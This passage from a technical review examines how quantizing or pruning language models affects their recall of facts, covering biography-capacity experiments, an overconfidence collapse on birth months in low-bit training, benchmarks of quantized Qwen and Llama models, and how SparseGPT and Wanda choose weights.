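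Much of the gap appears even when both methods measure the same model. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) applied both to their own 16-bit biography models in *Linger and Lose*. The method of Morris and colleagues gave 3.0 to 3.3 bits per parameter for models of 10 and 25 million parameters, and 1.5 to 2.1 times as much as the biography formula across all the 16-bit models. The excess is information about individual people beyond the six attributes, but Paudel and Sheshappanavar could not determine what it is. The 2-bit figure is more relevant for a year or a dose that someone will ask about in new words.

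### Rounding a finished model, or training with few bits

Allen-Zhu and Li also quantized their trained models with auto_gptq, a software package based on GPTQ. Capacity stayed at 2 bits per parameter at 8 bits but fell to 0.7 at 4 bits. When they repeated the test with random strings in place of biographical details, 4-bit rounding did the most damage when the strings were long or came from a large pool. Exact numbers also come from large pools, which is a reason to expect 4-bit rounding to harm recall of them more than recall of, say, a person's gender. This is an inference, because the test did not use numbers.

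Allen-Zhu and Li suspected that good 4-bit models would need quantization during training. Paudel and Sheshappanavar tested this in September 2026 by training models of 2.5 to 50 million parameters from scratch on the same kind of biographies. The models had 16-bit, 8-bit, 4-bit, 3-bit or three-valued weights. A three-valued weight is −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scale, so it can carry at most 1.58 bits. Each model received 2.25 bits of facts per parameter, slightly more than it could store.

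They also rounded the weights of trained 16-bit models by four methods: simple rounding to the nearest value, GPTQ, AWQ (which protects the most important weights by rescaling parts of each layer before rounding) and NF4 (which uses 16 unevenly spaced values). The table gives the capacity, in bits per parameter, of the models with 25 million parameters. The 16-bit original has a capacity of 1.72.

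| Method | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Three values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest value | 1.710 | 0.136 | 0 | 0 |
| AWQ | 1.672 | 0.122 | 0 | 0 |
| GPTQ | 1.674 | 0.142 | 0 | 0 |
| NF4 | – | 0.174 | – | – |
| Low-bit training, standard schedule | 1.593 | 0.999 | 0.551 | 0.155 |
| Low-bit training, short cooldown | 1.684 | 1.229 | 0.898 | 0.412 |

At 8 bits, the choice of method makes little difference. At 4 bits, GPTQ keeps 8% of the original capacity, while low-bit training keeps 58% or 71%, depending on the training schedule. Below 4 bits, every rounding method scores zero, meaning that the model's predictions are, in total, no better than random guessing. The model could still recall some individual facts, since confident errors on others can cancel the credit for them.

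Starting from a good 16-bit model doesn't help three-valued training either. Paudel and Sheshappanavar switched such a model to three-valued weights and continued training. The model lost about 90% of its stored knowledge within 25 exposures, then recovered only to the level of a model trained with three-valued weights from the start. They did not test rounding methods that learn the permitted weight values, which might do better.

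These figures give a rough guide for a fixed amount of memory. One gigabyte holds a billion 8-bit weights or two billion 4-bit weights. If the rates in the table held at that size, the 8-bit weights would store 1.6 to 1.7 billion bits of facts. The 4-bit weights would store 2.0 to 2.5 billion if training had included the rounding, but less than 0.3 billion after GPTQ. Allen-Zhu and Li measured a milder loss, but even at their rates the 4-bit weights would store 1.4 billion bits, compared with 2 billion for the 8-bit weights. For factual recall, an 8-bit model with half as many weights would therefore be the better choice unless the 4-bit model's training had included the rounding.

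Rounding to 4 bits left 35% of capacity in one paper and 8% in the other. The rounding method is unlikely to explain the difference, because all four methods in the table give similar results. The sample text that GPTQ uses doesn't explain it either, since retention changed by less than 0.03 when Paudel and Sheshappanavar varied that text.

A better candidate explanation is how full the models were. Allen-Zhu and Li report the highest capacity among many combinations of model size and number of people, so their 0.7 comes from whichever combination withstood rounding best. Paudel and Sheshappanavar tested models that had more facts to learn than they could hold, which probably left little spare capacity to absorb rounding errors. Model size may also matter, since Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with up to 500 million parameters. The choice of which weights to round may matter too. The auto_gptq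 package normally leaves the tables that translate between tokens and internal signals at 16 bits, while Paudel and Sheshappanavar's low-bit models store them in 4 bits. Neither paper varies these factors one at a time.

### The birth month

Under the standard schedule, the three-valued model keeps only 9% of the 16-bit model's capacity. With 50 million parameters, the share falls to 6%. Most of this loss is due to something other than forgetting.

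The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. On the standard schedule, it starts at 0.0005 and falls gradually to a tenth of that. In all six runs, the three-valued models with 25 million parameters reached a capacity of about 0.34, then lost most of it as the learning rate fell from 0.00016 to 0.0001. Paudel and Sheshappanavar then continued training two models from before the collapse at various fixed rates. All eight runs at rates between 0.0001 and 0.0002 collapsed, after 170 to 410 exposures, so the damage comes from time spent at those rates, not from the decrease itself. Returning collapsed models to the original rate for 250 exposures did not repair them.

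The losses on individual attributes show what had changed. This is one of the models before and after 250 exposures at a rate of 0.0001:

| | Blind guessing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity, bits per parameter | 0 | 0.338 | 0.117 |
| Loss on birth month, nats | 2.49 | 2.58 | 7.21 |
| Loss on birth day, nats | 3.33 | 3.20 | 3.17 |
| Loss on birth year, nats | 5.30 | 2.97 | 2.72 |
| Birth years correct | 0.5% | 32% | 36% |
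| Loss on birth city, nats | 5.30 | 4.59 | 4.39 |

Capacity fell by two thirds, yet the model got slightly more birth years right than before. Only its predictions of the birth month got worse. The model had never learned the month and guessed it correctly about one time in 12 both before and after the fall, but it became more confident in its wrong guesses. A loss of 7.21 nats corresponds to giving the correct month a probability of about one in 1,350.

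Under the formula, this overconfidence counts as a large loss of knowledge. The month now contributes −6.8 bits per person, which roughly cancels the credit for all the other attributes combined. Paudel and Sheshappanavar count a negative attribute total as zero, and almost all that remains of the 0.117 is credit for names.

The overconfidence comes from the model's last layer, the output head, which has a row of weights for every token. Multiplying a row by the model's internal signal gives that token's score, and the largest scores get nearly all the probability. Training adjusts the rows in response to errors, so the adjustments stop once the model learns a value but continue if it never does. In one run, the average size of the rows for the 12 months grew from 18.5 to 41.7, while the other rows shrank slightly. The highest month score rose from 431 to 11,879. With scores that large, small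 random differences are enough to give one month almost all the probability.

Paudel and Sheshappanavar confirmed this by changing the biographies. The collapse disappeared when they removed the month, and also when the first name determined the month, because the model could then learn it. Moving the date to the end of the biography made no difference. When they deleted the birth date and added an unrelated random label with 12 possible values, capacity fell to the collapsed level again. Replacing the 12 months with 200 random values prevented the collapse, even though each month then held more bits to store. The model learned part of this information, getting 37% of the months right.

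Spending less time at the harmful learning rates prevents the collapse. A schedule with a short cooldown keeps the learning rate at its peak for the first 90% of training, then lowers it. It passes through the harmful range in about 23 exposures, compared with about 230 on the standard schedule, and the three-valued model ends with a capacity of 0.412 instead of 0.155. Making the output head learn ten times more slowly also prevented the collapse in new models, which ended with a capacity of about 0.37.

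Overconfidence about the month also explains part of the short cooldown's gain at 4 and 3 bits. On the standard schedule, the models at those precisions became overconfident, with month losses between 4.7 and 7.2 nats. Based on the formula, the month accounts for roughly 70% of the difference between the two schedules. The rest is a real gain in stored facts.

Paudel and Sheshappanavar leave open how much knowledge the collapse destroys. If each attribute with negative credit counts as zero, the 50-million-parameter model keeps 11% of the 16-bit capacity instead of 6%. The 25-million-parameter models show no loss when measured with the method of Morris and colleagues, with 0.557 bits per parameter before the collapse and 0.567 after. This result and the unchanged losses on other attributes suggest that the collapse destroys very little knowledge. The models that did not collapse provide the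 more dependable estimate. With a short cooldown, three-valued models of 10 to 50 million parameters keep about a quarter of the 16-bit capacity, and all three ways of counting give this result at 25 and 50 million parameters.

Failure to learn the month could also help explain the disagreement over 4-bit rounding. The 16-bit model that Paudel and Sheshappanavar rounded had probably not learned the month either. In their tests, a 16-bit model of the same size guessed the month at chance and already gave scores as high as 1,878 within the date. Rounding errors of a few percent in such large scores might make a model confidently wrong and cancel out its credit for facts it still stores. Scoring each attribute of the rounded models separately would test this inference.

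A confident guess is worse for a user than an uncertain one, even if both are correct equally often. Before the collapse, the model spread probability almost evenly over the months, which would have shown that it did not know the answer. After the collapse, a check based on entropy would not flag the guess.

### Why perplexity misses the loss

Most developers would not have noticed the missing facts, because they judge low-bit training by perplexity or scores on general tests. The three-valued models with 10 million parameters show this most clearly, because their results do not depend on how one treats negative credit. Their perplexity was 1.41 times that of the 16-bit models, but their capacity was lower by a factor of 4.3.

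Perplexity averages over every token, and most tokens in a biography belong to stock phrases that even a poor model predicts well. If a model loses 30 of the 47.6 bits of facts in a 60-token biography, its average loss rises by only half a bit per token, which multiplies perplexity by 1.41.

When a model collapsed, its training loss rose by 0.14 to 0.19 nats. This rise is easier to notice within a single training run than in a comparison of different models' final losses, which hides the problem.

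### A year against a city

Birth years and birth cities each have 200 possible values, so each takes 7.6 bits to store. Unlike real founding years, they therefore allow a comparison between a number and a name that contain the same amount of information. One three-valued model with a short cooldown stored 4.1 bits of the year and 1.3 bits of the city. It gave the correct year for 40% of people, while a 16-bit model of the same size learned the year almost perfectly.

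The order of the facts seems to matter more than whether they are numbers or names, so these results don't show that numbers are easier to keep. The date originally came before the city in these biographies. When Paudel and Sheshappanavar moved the date to the end, the city became the first value in the text, and the three-valued model got the city right for 98% of people. The test also makes years easier to recall than they are in practice, because each year is a single token and no other number in the text competes with it. Still, these experiments don't suggest that low-bit weights are especially bad at storing numbers.

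### Why rules win over isolated facts

Several recent papers try to explain what a model leaves out when it has too little capacity. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, divide the information a model retains from its training data into general rules (such as the rule that a father's mother is a grandmother), isolated facts that no rule implies, and a record of which examples were in the training data. All three share the same limited capacity, so any bits used for rules are unavailable for facts.

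They derive a minimum error rate from this. When true claims are rare among plausible ones, a model that accepts every true fact must also accept at least a fraction 2^−b of the false claims, where b is the number of bits per fact left after storing rules and training records. Suppose a founding year has 500 candidates and the model has 5 bits left for it. The model will accept at least one in 32 of the wrong years, or about 16. With 9 bits, the minimum falls to about one wrong year.

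Xu and colleagues also trained small models, with 0.66 to 18.4 million parameters, on artificial networks of facts resembling family trees. They kept the number of training examples the same and raised the number of rules from 16 to 6,400. At a given size, models trained on more rules generally accepted more false versions of the isolated facts, and larger models accepted fewer. The facts linked arbitrary symbols, not numbers.

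This shows that rules and facts compete for capacity, but Xu and colleagues note that their limits do not determine how training divides it. Training probably favours rules in most cases, because one rule improves predictions on many examples and an isolated fact improves them on one. *Too Big to Think* (2025) reports a similar pattern in arithmetic, where small models learned rules that they could apply to new cases and larger models tended to memorise the examples.

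*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies the question in simpler systems that sort random points into two groups. Most points follow a rule, and the rest have random labels, which play the role of facts. A system with enough spare capacity can both learn the rule and memorise the random labels. But training often includes a penalty on large weights, and the penalty that gives the best results on the rule can make the system forget random labels. A developer who tunes a model for performance on new problems could therefore unintentionally reduce its factual recall, although applying this result to language models is an inference.

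The birth month results slightly support this reasoning in an actual language model. The three-valued model didn't learn the months when they were random, but it did when the first name determined them, even though the same 12 answers were possible. One rule then covered 1.2 million people, whereas storing their months separately would have taken more than 4 million bits. This reasoning applies to models that are small or low-precision during training. It doesn't apply to rounding a finished model, because there is no further training to shift capacity between facts and rules.

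### From 50 million parameters to billions

The low-bit training results come from models of at most 50 million parameters, hundreds of times smaller than many models people run on their own computers, and some of the results at 50 million parameters rest on a single run. The capacity of 2 bits per parameter has better support, since Allen-Zhu and Li found it across a 500-fold range of sizes and in several model designs. In both papers, 8-bit rounding reduces capacity little or not at all. The largest models in *Linger and Lose* kept only 75% of capacity when trained with 8-bit weights on the standard schedule, but that figure comes from one run and includes overconfident predictions of the month.

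How much a model loses at lower precision depends on how full it is. When trained on only 371,000 invented people, three-valued models kept 49% of the 16-bit capacity at 25 million parameters and 78% at 50 million, even on the standard schedule. Large commercial models train on far more text than they can store, which suggests they are full. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. However, real text repeats some facts millions of times and others hardly at all, while every invented person appears equally often, so this test cannot show whether common facts survive rounding that erases rare ones.

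Real text may also lack values that, like the birth month, a model never learns. Paudel and Sheshappanavar did not test whether it contains any. Serial numbers and phone numbers are obvious candidates, but their digits also occur in numbers that a model can predict, which might keep the corresponding weights from growing without limit.

Quantization has done much less damage in tests of models trained on real text. The quantized models in *UniComp* lost little on knowledge tests, and Paudel and Sheshappanavar cite 3-bit GPTQ models that remain usable on ordinary benchmarks, whereas their own 3-bit models scored zero on the biography test. Larger models may tolerate rounding better. But many of those benchmarks are multiple-choice, while the biography test requires a model to recall a complete birth date.

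## Real models quantized to eight, four, three and two bits

The biography experiments did not show whether a large model trained on real text would lose as much. In *Quantization hurts knowledge nonlinearly* (2026), Piotr Migdał tested 55 quantized versions of Qwen3.6 27B, an open 27-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on Li's 1,400 questions. The results, published on a software company's blog, cover only this model. Migdał gives no separate score for the questions about years, so the results describe facts in general.

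The original model, with 16-bit weights, answered this share of the questions correctly in each tier of obscurity:

| Tier | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 99.5% | 97.5% | 78.5% | 38% | 10% | 3% | 4% |

The average is 47%, which matches Li's line for a model of this size. Versions larger than 20 gigabytes, roughly those with 5 bits or more, did as well as the original, although a test of this length could miss a loss of about one point. Scores dropped among the 3-bit versions and faster among the 2-bit ones. Migdał considers 8 bits a safe choice and a well-made 4-bit version probably good enough.

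These bit counts are nominal. In *Do Qwen3.6 27B quantizations break the pelican?*, Migdał's companion test, the 16-bit original takes up 54.7 gigabytes, a popular 4-bit version 17.1 and the smallest 2-bit version 9.6. The 4-bit version therefore averages 5 bits per weight and the 2-bit version 2.8. The averages are higher than the nominal counts because the files also store a scale for each small block of weights, and many keep the most sensitive weights at higher precision. One nominal 3-bit version averages 4 bits, which may partly explain why 3-bit versions of Qwen still work while the 3-bit biography models scored zero.

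Quantized models lose the most obscure facts first. Migdał shows this in a chart, without figures for each tier. But the original model knew so little in tiers 5 to 7 that forgetting all of it would lower the average score by only 2.4 points. The chart of overall scores runs from 35% to 50%, so the smallest versions may have lost ten points or more. If so, most of the loss came from better-known facts, such as the composer of the opera *Prince Igor* (tier 3) or the highest mountain in Oceania (tier 4).

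Recall fell almost linearly as a quantized version's probabilities moved further from the original's, with a correlation of −0.981 between recall and KL divergence. KL divergence also explained differences between versions with the same nominal precision. On 120 competition mathematics problems, one 3-bit version solved 73% and another 54%, while the original solved 71%. Versions with a divergence below 0.05 did about as well as the original, and all those above 0.08 did worse.

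Both quantities get worse as a model loses bits, which makes a correlation this strong less surprising. Because of the correlation, KL divergence can rank versions of one model by how many facts they have lost, but it can't identify which facts.

### Recall by method and by type of fact

Wang and colleagues tested more models at fewer levels of precision. For each of 9,696 prompts, the models had to produce a single missing item, such as the current head of the company that created Visual Basic, without a list of options. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the original models and for versions quantized with GPTQ, AWQ and bitsandbytes, a common software package that rounds weights as it loads them.

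| Model | Original | 8 bits, bitsandbytes | 4 bits, bitsandbytes | 4 bits, GPTQ | 4 bits, AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 77.6 | 77.0 | 72.2 | 71.4 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.3 | 63.0 | 60.7 | 60.1 | 60.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.1 | 73.1 | 70.3 | 25.2 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.5 | 72.4 | 70.5 | 71.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.3 | 78.2 | 76.8 | 76.8 | 76.7 |

(The results label Llama3's GPTQ version as 8-bit, but the list of models gives it as 4-bit, and the score fits that better.)

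At 8 bits the loss is at most 0.7 points. At 4 bits, with one exception, the loss is modest, at about 5 to 6 points for Llama3-8B, 3 for the 7B Qwen model and 1.5 for the 72B one. Within the Qwen family, smaller models lose more, but Llama3-8B loses about twice as much as a Qwen model of nearly the same size. A model's design and training seem to matter at least as much as its size.

The exception is the 14B Qwen model, which falls to 25.2% under GPTQ. It kept 79% accuracy on capital cities but dropped from 59% to 1% on the names of people's mothers. Yet on another set of factual questions in the same paper, the model's 4-bit GPTQ version scored 32% against the original's 35%, and 45% against the original's 40%. A fault in the software or the test run is a more likely explanation than a loss of two thirds of the model's knowledge.

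Accuracy fell most on facts that a model already recalled unreliably. With 4-bit bitsandbytes weights, the 7B Qwen model still named every capital city in the test, but its accuracy fell from 49% to 39% on company heads and from 39% to 32% on mothers. Other scores rose, from 44% to 46% on musicians' instruments for the same version and from 93% to 97% on currencies for the AWQ version. Rounding adds no facts to a model, but when two answers are almost equally likely, it can change the model's choice to the right one. In a small category, one or two such changes are enough to move the score by a few points.

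The test includes two numeric categories, the years in which presidents were born and elected, but they can't show the effect of quantization because both Qwen models with published results by category scored 0% on them even before compression. A model with 14 billion parameters almost certainly knows some of these years, so the zeros probably come from the way the test checks answers. Qwen models write a year as four separate digits, so a check that expects a whole word could easily mark a correct year wrong.

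*Compress and Forget* (2026) measures numbers separately, but it tests whether models can retrieve them from the prompt, not recall them from their weights. Three models had to find a numeric value in a prompt that also contained many competing values. Accuracy fell from about 100% to between 65% and 70% as the number of competitors grew, and 4-bit weights made no consistent difference. The result gives no sign that 4-bit weights make a model worse at handling numbers in general, but it can't show whether they preserve a memorized fact such as a founding year.

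### Models with one to four billion parameters

Quantization harms small models more easily. In *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, Lee, Park and colleagues compared quantized models with 1 to 405 billion parameters on 13 sets of questions and tasks, including MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options. The 1B version of Llama 3.2 scored 45.4% on MMLU before quantization and 40.2–40.5% at 4 bits, depending on the method. Guessing would give 25%, so the model lost about a quarter of its lead over guessing. The 3B version fell from 59.6% to 57.9–58.9%, which is 2–5% of its lead. Neither model lost more than 0.1 points with 8-bit floating-point weights.

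Rahimov (2026), in *Capability-Specific Degradation of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested seven models in this size range at 16 and 4 bits. The paper's test of factual knowledge uses multiple-choice school science questions rather than recall. Five models lost 2.4–3.4% of their score, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 9.3% and one gained 1.7%. The margin of error on a single score could explain most of these changes, but probably not the 9.3% loss.

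Both results come from multiple-choice tests. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) tested four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters on two sets of closed-book trivia questions that required written answers. But it rounded the activations, the signals that pass from one layer to the next while the model runs. Rounding activations to 4 bits is harsher than rounding the weights alone, so the size of the loss doesn't apply to the other tests here.

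With the best settings for each model, perplexity rose by 6–16% and the number of correct trivia answers fell by 10–23%. When the model was given a short passage containing the answer, the score fell by at most 6%. In 33 of 34 comparisons between settings of the same model, the setting that raised perplexity more also caused the larger drop in correct trivia answers. A developer can therefore use perplexity to choose between two such settings, but not to estimate how many facts the model will lose.

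Sathyanarayanan and Xu also found that a fact none of the other three models knew was six to eight times as likely to be lost as one that all three knew. Different rounding methods removed largely the same facts, and so did random noise of the same size. This supports the pattern in Migdał's test and suggests that obscure facts are lost first because the model stores them weakly, whatever the disturbance.

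*Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) fits separate formulas to memorisation, application and reasoning, and finds reasoning the most sensitive to precision. This is some evidence that facts are not the most fragile part of a model. The proposed reason is that errors accumulate over a chain of steps. Recalling a year involves no such chain, although a model that writes the year digit by digit can make an error at each digit.

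### Text that a model knows by heart

Reciting a memorised passage word for word, like recalling an exact number, leaves no room for paraphrase. *Bits and Memories* (Sasi, 2026) measured how well the Pythia models, whose training text is public, recite such passages after quantization. Each passage has 64 tokens and comes from a published list of sequences that the model has memorised. Sasi gave the model the first 32 tokens and counted a success only if it produced the next 32 exactly. For comparison, Sasi also measured perplexity on other text.

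| Parameters | Passages reproduced, original | Passages reproduced, 4 bits | Share kept | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 75.6% | 29.4% | 39% | 41% |
| 410 million | 83.4% | 22.8% | 27% | 73% |
| 1 billion | 83.0% | 59.6% | 72% | 4% |

At 8 bits, every model still reproduced at least 97% of the passages it had reproduced before quantization. At 4 bits, all three models lost exact reproduction faster than general ability. The 410-million-parameter model got an average of about 28 of the 32 tokens right before its first mistake without quantization, and about 12 after quantization. A second rounding method, which Sasi wrote independently, gave similar results.

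Sasi compared three model sizes, and the middle one kept the smallest share of its memorised text. Sasi's conclusion that larger models keep a larger share may be true, but these results are weak support for it.

Part of the gap between memory and general ability comes from the strictness of the test, in which one wrong token fails a whole passage. If every token had the same independent chance of staying correct after quantization, an error rate of only 1% per token would make the billion-parameter model fail on 28% of the passages. At that rate, all four digits of a year would stay correct 96% of the time. For the 410-million-parameter model, the same calculation gives an error rate of 4% per token, and the year would stay correct 85% of the time. Real tokens aren't equally likely to stay correct, and a model may lose an arbitrary digit more easily than the next word of a familiar phrase.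 Still, the calculation suggests that errors are less likely in a short number than in a long passage, and more likely in a long reference number or a table of doses than in a year.

This tests recall of memorised text, not of numeric facts. The prompt supplies 32 tokens of the exact original wording, whereas a user asking for a founding year will phrase the question differently. One wrong word anywhere in the passage counts as a failure, and Sasi doesn't report whether the mistakes fell on numbers. When Merullo and colleagues edited a model's weights, recitation also fell much further than closed-book recall. The loss of memorised passages therefore probably overstates the loss of facts.

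### Where rounding weakens a fact

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that the word "opened" can draw on the name of the bridge before it. The feed-forward part then works somewhat like a lookup table. Its first weights, the keys, compare the incoming signal with thousands of stored patterns. For each match, the last weights, the values, add a stored contribution to the signal. A match on "Forth Bridge" might add a contribution that makes 1890 more likely a few layers later. In practice, many patterns contribute to each fact, and those patterns also contribute to many other facts.

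Rounding can make the wrong patterns match if it changes the keys too much. If it changes the values, the right patterns still match but contribute something slightly different from what the model learned.

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, traced this damage in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, quantized with GPTQ. They tested recall of facts such as birthplaces, professions and capital cities, but not numbers. They concentrated on facts that the original model recalled and the 4-bit version got wrong. These made up 27% of the facts the original recalled for Llama 3.1 8B, and about 12% for the other three. These figures are higher than those of Wang and colleagues partly because they don't subtract facts that only the 4-bit version got right.

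At 4 bits, the model worked much like the original but less precisely, and mostly the same patterns matched. Even for the lost facts, the output of the feed-forward parts had a similarity of about 0.8 to the original's, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The correct answer usually dropped a few places but stayed among the five most likely. Zhou and colleagues call this signal degradation.

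At 2 bits, the process broke down, which Zhou and colleagues call computation collapse. In the feed-forward parts, over 30% of the signals that switch patterns on or off changed sign, and the patterns that responded most strongly were almost entirely different from those in the original model. The output bore no relation to the original. The correct answer fell thousands of places in the model's ranking, and the model produced common tokens such as "the" or a full stop.

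The first of these failures is more dangerous for a person who needs an exact number, because it is harder to notice. A reader can easily spot the second failure when the model gives a word like "the" instead of a founding year. In the first, the right year is still among the top candidates but another year ranks higher, so the model will probably give a plausible wrong year in an otherwise normal sentence. This claim about years is an inference from results on names and places.

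Zhou and colleagues rounded one part of each model at a time and checked how many of the lost facts it could still recall. Llama 3.1 8B recalled 38% with only its feed-forward weights rounded and 54% with only its attention weights rounded, though the feed-forward parts also contain most of the weights. Within the feed-forward parts, rounding the values left 50% of the facts intact and rounding the keys left 71%, although there are twice as many key weights. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern. In Qwen3-8B, rounding the keys did about as much damage as rounding the values, and in Gemma 2 9B it did more.

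Quantization errors may start in early layers and only become visible in late ones, which would reconcile two studies that seem to disagree about which layers matter. Wang and colleagues estimated how much each neuron contributed to the correct answer and found that quantization reduced these contributions mostly in late layers. Zhou and colleagues found that rounding just the first few layers of Llama and Mistral was enough to cause a sharp drop in recall, while in Qwen and Gemma the loss built up gradually. An error introduced early passes through every later layer, including those near the end, where the correct answer should become more likely than the alternatives.

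Only signal degradation could be repaired without further training. In Llama 3.1, Zhou and colleagues kept the first two layers at 8 bits, which raised the average from 4 to 4.25 bits per weight and recovered 68% of the lost facts. Also amplifying the output of the layer where the model's predictions had the lowest entropy raised this to 75%. With adjustments for each model, the combined repair recovered between 64% and 81%. These percentages cover only facts that the 4-bit version had lost, so they don't show how many correct answers the repair might make wrong. Amplifying a prediction also makes the model more confident in it, which is harmful if the prediction is wrong.

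None of this worked at 2 bits. When only the first two layers of Llama 3.1 were at 2 bits and the other 30 were at full precision, the model kept 42% of the facts that had survived 4-bit rounding. Compensation, which adds a small set of extra weights to offset the rounding errors, didn't help either. Zhou and colleagues conclude that such a model needs retraining.

Migdał's 2-bit versions still answered many questions, but this doesn't contradict the finding, because they average at least 2.8 bits per weight and some use extra bits for the most sensitive parts. Zhou and colleagues note that the two kinds of failure depend on how severe the damage is, not strictly on the number of bits.

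### The same score with different answers

A quantized model can match the original's score and still answer different questions correctly. To measure this overlap, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) propose Correctness Agreement in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, defined as the share of questions that both models get right. If both score 60%, it can range from 20%, where each model is right about another 40% that the other gets wrong, to 60%, where both are right about exactly the same questions.

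In one of their examples, Vicuna-7B scores 52% on a set of language puzzles both before and after quantization to 6 bits, but Correctness Agreement is only 29%, so about 23% of the answers went from right to wrong and another 23% from wrong to right. The example is weaker evidence than it looks because the puzzles have two options. A score of 52% is close to guessing, and two models guessing independently with that accuracy would both be right 27% of the time.

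Other figures in the paper should also be read with caution. Llama 3.1 8B falls from 81% to 64% on school science questions at 8 bits, but Lee and colleagues found no loss on similar questions with a version of the same model at 8 bits. The original and quantized models probably ran under different test conditions. Rababah and colleagues also report that 31.8% of decisions flipped in the best case, but this includes questions that both models got wrong. Their accuracy figures imply that about 15% of answers changed between right and wrong.

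Singh (2026) provides better evidence in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, which collects 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In 145 of them, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. The share of answers that changed between right and wrong was typically about five times the difference in accuracy. In a typical comparison on MMLU, 14% of answers changed. Singh calculates that with that much change, a test needs about 2,160 questions to establish that two models are within 2 points of each other.

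Singh also compared GPTQ with AWQ at 4 bits. Both methods use a sample of text to guide the rounding, and in five of eight comparisons, changing the sample changed which method did better. The half-point differences between them in the tests by Wang and colleagues are therefore weak evidence of which is better for factual recall.

Gained and lost answers are less likely to cancel out when a model has to write the answer itself, because lucky guesses are rarer without options to pick from. In the trivia tests by Sathyanarayanan and Xu, each quantized model lost between three and seventeen times as many correct answers as it gained. Gains should therefore offset fewer losses in a written test of exact numbers, though none of these studies included one.

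### A large quantized model or a small one?

A fixed amount of memory can hold either a small model at full precision or a larger one with rounded weights. In the biography experiments, an 8-bit model stored more facts than a 4-bit model with twice as many weights, unless the 4-bit model's training had included the rounding. Wang and colleagues' results allow the same comparison for real facts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5 models, grouped by the approximate memory their weights need, not counting the scales. It omits the faulty GPTQ result.

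| Memory | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 GB | – | 7B: 63.0–63.2 | 14B: 70.3–70.6 |
| 14–16 GB | 7B: 63.3 | 14B: 73.0–73.1 | 32B: 70.5–71.5 |
| 28–36 GB | 14B: 73.1 | 32B: 72.4 | 72B: 76.7–76.8 |

The larger 4-bit model scores higher than the smaller unquantized model in both comparisons, by 7 to 8 points in one and nearly 4 in the other. It also scores higher than the smaller 8-bit model in two of three comparisons. It scores lower in the third because the 32B model recalled slightly less than the 14B model even before quantization. So the warning from the biography experiments doesn't hold at 4 bits for models trained on real text, at least with the rounding methods and model sizes in this table.

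Among smaller models, a 4-bit model can also outscore an unquantized model that has fewer parameters but takes more memory. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, Lee and colleagues report that Llama 3.2 3B at 4 bits scores at least 57.9% and takes 1.5 gigabytes, while the unquantized 1B model scores 45.4% and takes 2 gigabytes. Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits scores at least 66% and takes 4 gigabytes, while the unquantized 3B model scores 59.6% and takes 6 gigabytes. Davidsson and Nugues (2026), in *K-Quantization and its Impact on Output Performance*, tested eight models with 2 to 70 billion parameters and found that larger models generally withstood low precision better, though the performance of some larger models also dropped sharply at the lowest precision levels.

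The advantage shrinks as the number of bits falls. The 4-bit version of Qwen3.6 27B takes up 17.1 gigabytes and probably scores close to the original's 47%. Li's line predicts 39% for a 16-bit model of the same size and 43% for an 8-bit one, if 8-bit rounding doesn't lower the score. The smallest version of Qwen takes up 9.6 gigabytes and appears to score about 35%, which is what the line predicts for a 16-bit model of that size. An 8-bit model of that size, with about 9 billion parameters, should reach 39%.

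## Pruned models, and whether their facts survive

Pruning deletes some of a model's weights, whereas quantization slightly changes nearly all of them. Researchers disagree about how pruning affects a model's recall of facts. Experiments from 2023 found that pruned models lose facts well before they lose the ability to find an answer in the prompt. *UniComp*, from 2026, concludes that facts survive pruning well and that reasoning suffers most. Much of this disagreement comes from how researchers asked the questions. None of the studies reports numeric answers separately, so applying their results to years or doses is an inference.

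### How SparseGPT and Wanda choose weights

Each output of a layer is a sum of incoming signals, each multiplied by a weight. Wanda and SparseGPT are both designed to find weights whose removal would change these sums as little as possible on a sample of text.

The pruning method Wanda scores each weight by its size times the strength of its input signal. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, define strength as the square root of the sum of the signal's squared values over all tokens in the sample. Strength matters because a few signals in large language models are about 100 times as strong as typical ones. Wanda compares only weights that feed the same output, so every output loses the same share of its weights.

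SparseGPT (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) also accounts for correlations between signals. Suppose an output is 0.3 × a + 0.5 × b, where both signals have an average square of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Deleting the weight 0.3 causes an average squared error of 0.3², or 0.09. Because b carries much of the same information as a, SparseGPT raises b's weight to 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.77, which reduces the error to 0.09 × (1 − 0.9²), or about 0.017.

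In general, the cost of deleting a weight w is

w² / [H⁻¹],

where H is a table of how strongly each pair of signals varies together, and [H⁻¹] is the entry for w's own signal in the inverse of that table. Sun and colleagues show that if one ignores the pairs and keeps only each signal's own strength, the formula becomes the square of Wanda's score. An exact solution would take far too long for a large model. SparseGPT therefore works through the weights column by column, choosing which to delete in blocks of 128 columns and adjusting only the columns it has not yet reached.

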